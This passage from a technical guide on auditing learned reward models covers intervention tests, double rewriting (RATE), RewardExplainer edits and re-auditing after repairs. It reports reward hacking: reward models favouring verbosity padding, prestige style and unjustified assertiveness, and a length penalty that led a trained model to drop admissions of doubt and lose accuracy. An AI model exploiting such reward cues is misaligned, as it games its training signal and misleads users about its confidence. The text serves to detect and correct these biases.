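*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes two ways that changing a game's screen can mislead. A distortion, such as blurring, changes the pixels without changing the state of the game. The resulting image may be unlike anything the network has seen, so the network's output may mean little. A "fat-hand" intervention changes the state but accidentally alters other relevant things too. For example, moving the player also changes the distance to every enemy.

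To check for distortion, an auditor can make a neutral edit of the same size, such as painting over an empty patch of sea in Seaquest. If this changes the output as much as removing the score does, the network may be reacting to a strange image. Impossible inputs can still be useful if the outputs follow a simple rule across several of them, as they did with Michaud and colleagues' hand-made grids. But they show what the network computes for states that an agent may never be able to reach.

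### Changing the score in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also show why a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, cannot replace an intervention. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

They then trained agents on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency maps as the player, which suggested that the agent might use it as a guide to its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a version of the games whose internal state researchers can edit, and changed the displayed score in four ways:

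- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step.

Across 50 samples of each condition, the changes made the agent play worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early. But the score's prominence in the saliency maps stayed close to its original pattern. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in points earned (0.04 to 0.27), so you could not have told from the maps alone which changes harmed the agent.

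This experiment tested agents, not reward networks. An agent's mistakes accumulate as it plays, so a small response to the score can have large consequences later. A reward network outputs a number for each input, so the auditor can compare its outputs for the original and edited inputs without playing the game. The result still supports intervening on a reward network instead of relying on a saliency map, but it does not show how often such networks use a displayed score.

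### Counterfactual trajectories

When the reward depends on a sequence of actions, the auditor can return to an earlier state and let the agent act differently, so that every state that follows is one the agent could reach. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* applies this idea to a reward network trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations of a grid game in which a player rescues seven people from a burning building.

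For each recorded game, a search program picks a starting point and tries other sequences of actions from there, looking for a short one that resembles the original but gets a clearly different average reward. It also gives priority to starting points where the choice of action matters, alternatives the agent might plausibly choose, and pairs unlike those already shown. The best search method took about 15 seconds per pair and produced sequences averaging fewer than three steps.

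To measure how much the pairs reveal, the researchers trained a second neural network, in effect a flexible but unreadable surrogate, to predict the rewards from 46 handcrafted features, such as the average distance from an object. Its predictions for unseen pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward network's outputs, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.36 even after the best rescaling. The researchers suggest that the features may have lost information, the examples may have been too few, or the reward itself may have been noisy.

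The evidence comes from one reward network in one game, and no one tested whether people could learn from the pairs. The method also requires an environment that can return to earlier states. Changing the action usually changes several features at once, so a pair does not isolate a cue. An auditor could adapt the search to look for pairs with the same concept that differ only in the suspected cue.

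### Rewriting text twice

Language models are heavy-handed editors. Asked to change one attribute, they often fix spelling or tidy the formatting as well, and a reward model may respond to that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, remove much of this error by rewriting every answer twice. If an answer already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The effect of the attribute is then

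effect = reward after removing and restoring it − reward after removing it

If the answer lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it again:

effect = reward after adding it − reward after adding and removing it

Both texts in each comparison have been through the language model, so the tidying should affect them equally.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos unasked, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original gives an estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the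 two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became more misleading as the number of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The method provably gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to that of the attribute. Length could easily violate the first condition, because shortening an answer removes details and lengthening it adds new ones. The estimate would then include the effect of those details.

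Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models and compared its estimates with the simple difference in average reward between answers with and without an attribute. This difference equals the weight of a yes-or-no feature in a least-squares surrogate with no other features, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence about surrogates, although only about the simplest kind. The simple difference greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of the data.

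The method is affordable, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. But no objective test can show whether a rewrite changed only the intended attribute, so someone has to read a sample. Adding an attribute can have a different effect from removing it, so the auditor should report the two effects separately. The effect of adding it matters more for predicting what training will encourage, because an agent gains reward by adding attributes the network rewards.

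### Testing explanations in both directions

*RewardExplainer* tests a stated reason for a reward model's preference by editing the answers and checking how their rewards change. It starts with two answers to the same prompt and a proposed behaviour, such as "answers the question directly", that is more evident in the higher-reward answer. One language model finds short phrases that show the behaviour, and another edits the text around them. The explanation passes only if adding the behaviour to the lower-reward answer raises its reward and removing it from the higher-reward answer lowers that answer's reward.

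The researchers used this feedback to train language models to write better explanations. Explanations that passed served as good examples, and others for the same pair of answers served as bad ones. These are the results for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, one of three reward models tested, on 300 new pairs of answers with three explanations each:

| Source of explanations | Adding works | Removing works | Both work | Predicts the preferred answer |
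|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Models trained on the feedback | 59–65% | 55–59% | 44–48% | 89–92% |

The contrastive explanations come from Jiang and colleagues' method, which chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Many of these attributes may have been too broad to distinguish the two answers. The trained models did much better, but more than half of their explanations still failed at least one edit.

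The last column is the most worrying for anyone who relies on fidelity, because it shows that an explanation can predict a preference without identifying its cause, just as a surrogate can. A language model read each explanation and judged which answer fitted it better. Using the best trained model's explanations, it picked the reward model's preferred answer 92% of the time, yet only 48% of those explanations passed both edits.

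The standard for passing is also fairly weak, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved rewards up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by chance. An auditor should require the change to be clearly larger than the effect of a neutral edit.

Even a large change in reward can be misleading, because an edit may alter more than the intended behaviour. One answer to "Why are waves always on land?" ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. To add the behaviour "asks which type of wave the user means", the editor replaced that question with a relevant one, and the reward rose by 2.47. Removing the same behaviour from the better answer lowered its reward by only 0.31. The larger gain probably came partly from deleting the odd question. Two language model judges rated such edits above 9 out of 10 on average,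 so a high quality score does not rule out this problem. When adding and removing a behaviour change the reward by very different amounts, it is worth reading the edited texts.

### Six suspects from fifty pairs

*RewardExplainer* can also propose cues that nobody has named. For another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers took 50 pairs of answers and kept a behaviour only if it passed both edits and the model had preferred the answer that people rejected. A language model then grouped and filtered the results, which left six suspects:

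| Suspect | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same content at greater length |
| Polished prestige style | Uses formal or technical wording to seem more expert |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the user's details without adding insight |
| Scope broadening | Adds related topics that the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Sounds more definite than the content justifies |
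| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise uncertainty ranges to seem well calibrated |

It is sensible to require that the model disagree with people, because an edit can show that the model rewards a behaviour but not that the reward is wrong. Still, 50 pairs is a small sample and people make mistakes, so these behaviours are only suspected of being wrongly rewarded.

A surrogate could easily miss that a reward model rewards both assertive wording and stated uncertainty. If an auditor used a single "confidence" feature, assertive wording would raise it and stated uncertainty would lower it. The two effects could cancel, leaving the surrogate with a weight near zero on confidence. The auditor would need a separate feature for each.

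### The verdict

The auditor now has three results for each suspected cue: whether the surrogate gives it a noticeable weight, whether the residuals vary with it, and whether changing it changes the network's output. The third result shows whether the network relies on the cue, and the first two show whether the surrogate revealed that reliance.

| Cue in surrogate? | Residual trace? | Effect of intervention? | Conclusion | Next step |
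|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The surrogate exposed the cue | Report the measured effect and repair the network |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The surrogate exposed the cue but describes its effect badly | Try a curve or an interaction, then repair the network |
| No | Yes | Yes | The surrogate omitted the cue, but the residuals revealed it | Add the cue, refit and repair the network |
| No | No | Yes | The surrogate hid the cue | Withdraw the rule and refit on decoupled data before repairing the network |
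| Yes | No | No | Probably a false alarm caused by a correlated feature | Check that the edit worked, then look for the other feature |
| Yes | Yes | No | The surrogate probably blames the wrong feature and fits badly | Check the edit, then revise the features and the form |
| No | Yes | No | Something that accompanies the cue probably left the trace | Test related cues, such as headings instead of length |
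| No | No | No | No sign that the network uses this cue | Clear this cue for the inputs tested, and test others |

Before fitting anything, the auditor should decide how large an effect counts as a "yes". One reasonable threshold is a change in reward big enough to flip the preference between two typical answers. Before accepting a "no", the auditor should check that the edit can detect reliance on a cue by trying the same edit on a network with a planted cue. If the reward doesn't change there either, the edit is faulty. Finally, a person has to decide whether the cue is spurious, because some features, such as whether an answer is correct, should affect the reward.

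When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the Seaquest network's input, its outputs became much noisier, which answers the third question. Nobody has published a surrogate of that network, so the other two answers come from the illustration. A surrogate with only "enemy destroyed" leaves out the display. An auditor who checks a few random frames will probably see no trace of the display in the residuals, and the verdict is that the surrogate hid the cue. An auditor who looks for frames where the two events differ will find a trace, and the verdict is that the residuals reveal the cue. In both cases the network relies on the display, and the next step is to mask it and retrain. Removing the score has no effect on the Breakout network, so the auditor can rule out reliance on the display there.

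Length in FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 illustrates the opposite mistake. A surrogate whose only feature is length would give it a large positive weight, as Reber and colleagues' simple comparison did. Rewriting the answers twice gives a much smaller effect. If that effect falls below the auditor's threshold, the verdict is a false alarm, whatever the residuals look like, and the surrogate's weight on length mostly reflects other features that accompany long answers. Otherwise, the auditor should report weak reliance on length, and give the effect of the edit instead of the surrogate's weight. The verdict applies only to the kind of lengthening tested, since padding an answer with repetition and adding detail may change the reward in opposite directions.

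### Auditing again after a repair

A repaired network needs a new audit, because removing one cue can increase the benefit of exploiting another. This happened in the length-penalty experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which trained a small language model on this reward:

reward = reward model's output − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers tried values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

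| Average result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so an engineer who checked only length and that test would have called the repair a success. The new fault probably arises because expressing caution takes extra words. At the strongest setting, a ten-token phrase such as an admission of doubt lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so training pushes the language model to drop it. Agreement with users' mistaken views did not change significantly, so not every correlated cue gets worse.

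Rerunning the old audit would not reliably catch such a shift. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this with an example in which the reward, the correction and the audit data stay the same and only the language model being trained differs. Depending on the starting model, the correction succeeds, adds a second bias alongside an improvement, replaces one bias with another, or removes something useful. Every score computed on the audit data is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward, because those data contain no information about what the trained model will write.

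Averages over many prompts can also hide a bad correction. The researchers re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models had negative correlations after the correction, three of them stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five corrected models favoured longer answers to the same question.

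Repairs guided by *RewardExplainer* need the same scrutiny. The researchers inserted the suspect behaviours into rejected answers and retrained RM-Mistral-7B to keep rejecting them. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the inserted behaviours. The test uses a fixed set of answers, so it cannot show whether a language model trained on the repaired reward would find a new cue to exploit. Reber and colleagues found a possible example of a new cue in a reward model designed to correct several biases in FsfairX. The model may have started to penalise complex answers, and its length bias had improved less than the simple comparison suggested.

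The second audit therefore needs answers produced by optimising the repaired reward, and *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting models. The auditor should then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in these answers, refit the surrogate to them, and repeat the edits for every cue on the list, including those that had no effect the first time. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published corrections for biased rewards and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. Even the fuller audit can rule out a shift only to the cues that the auditor measures.
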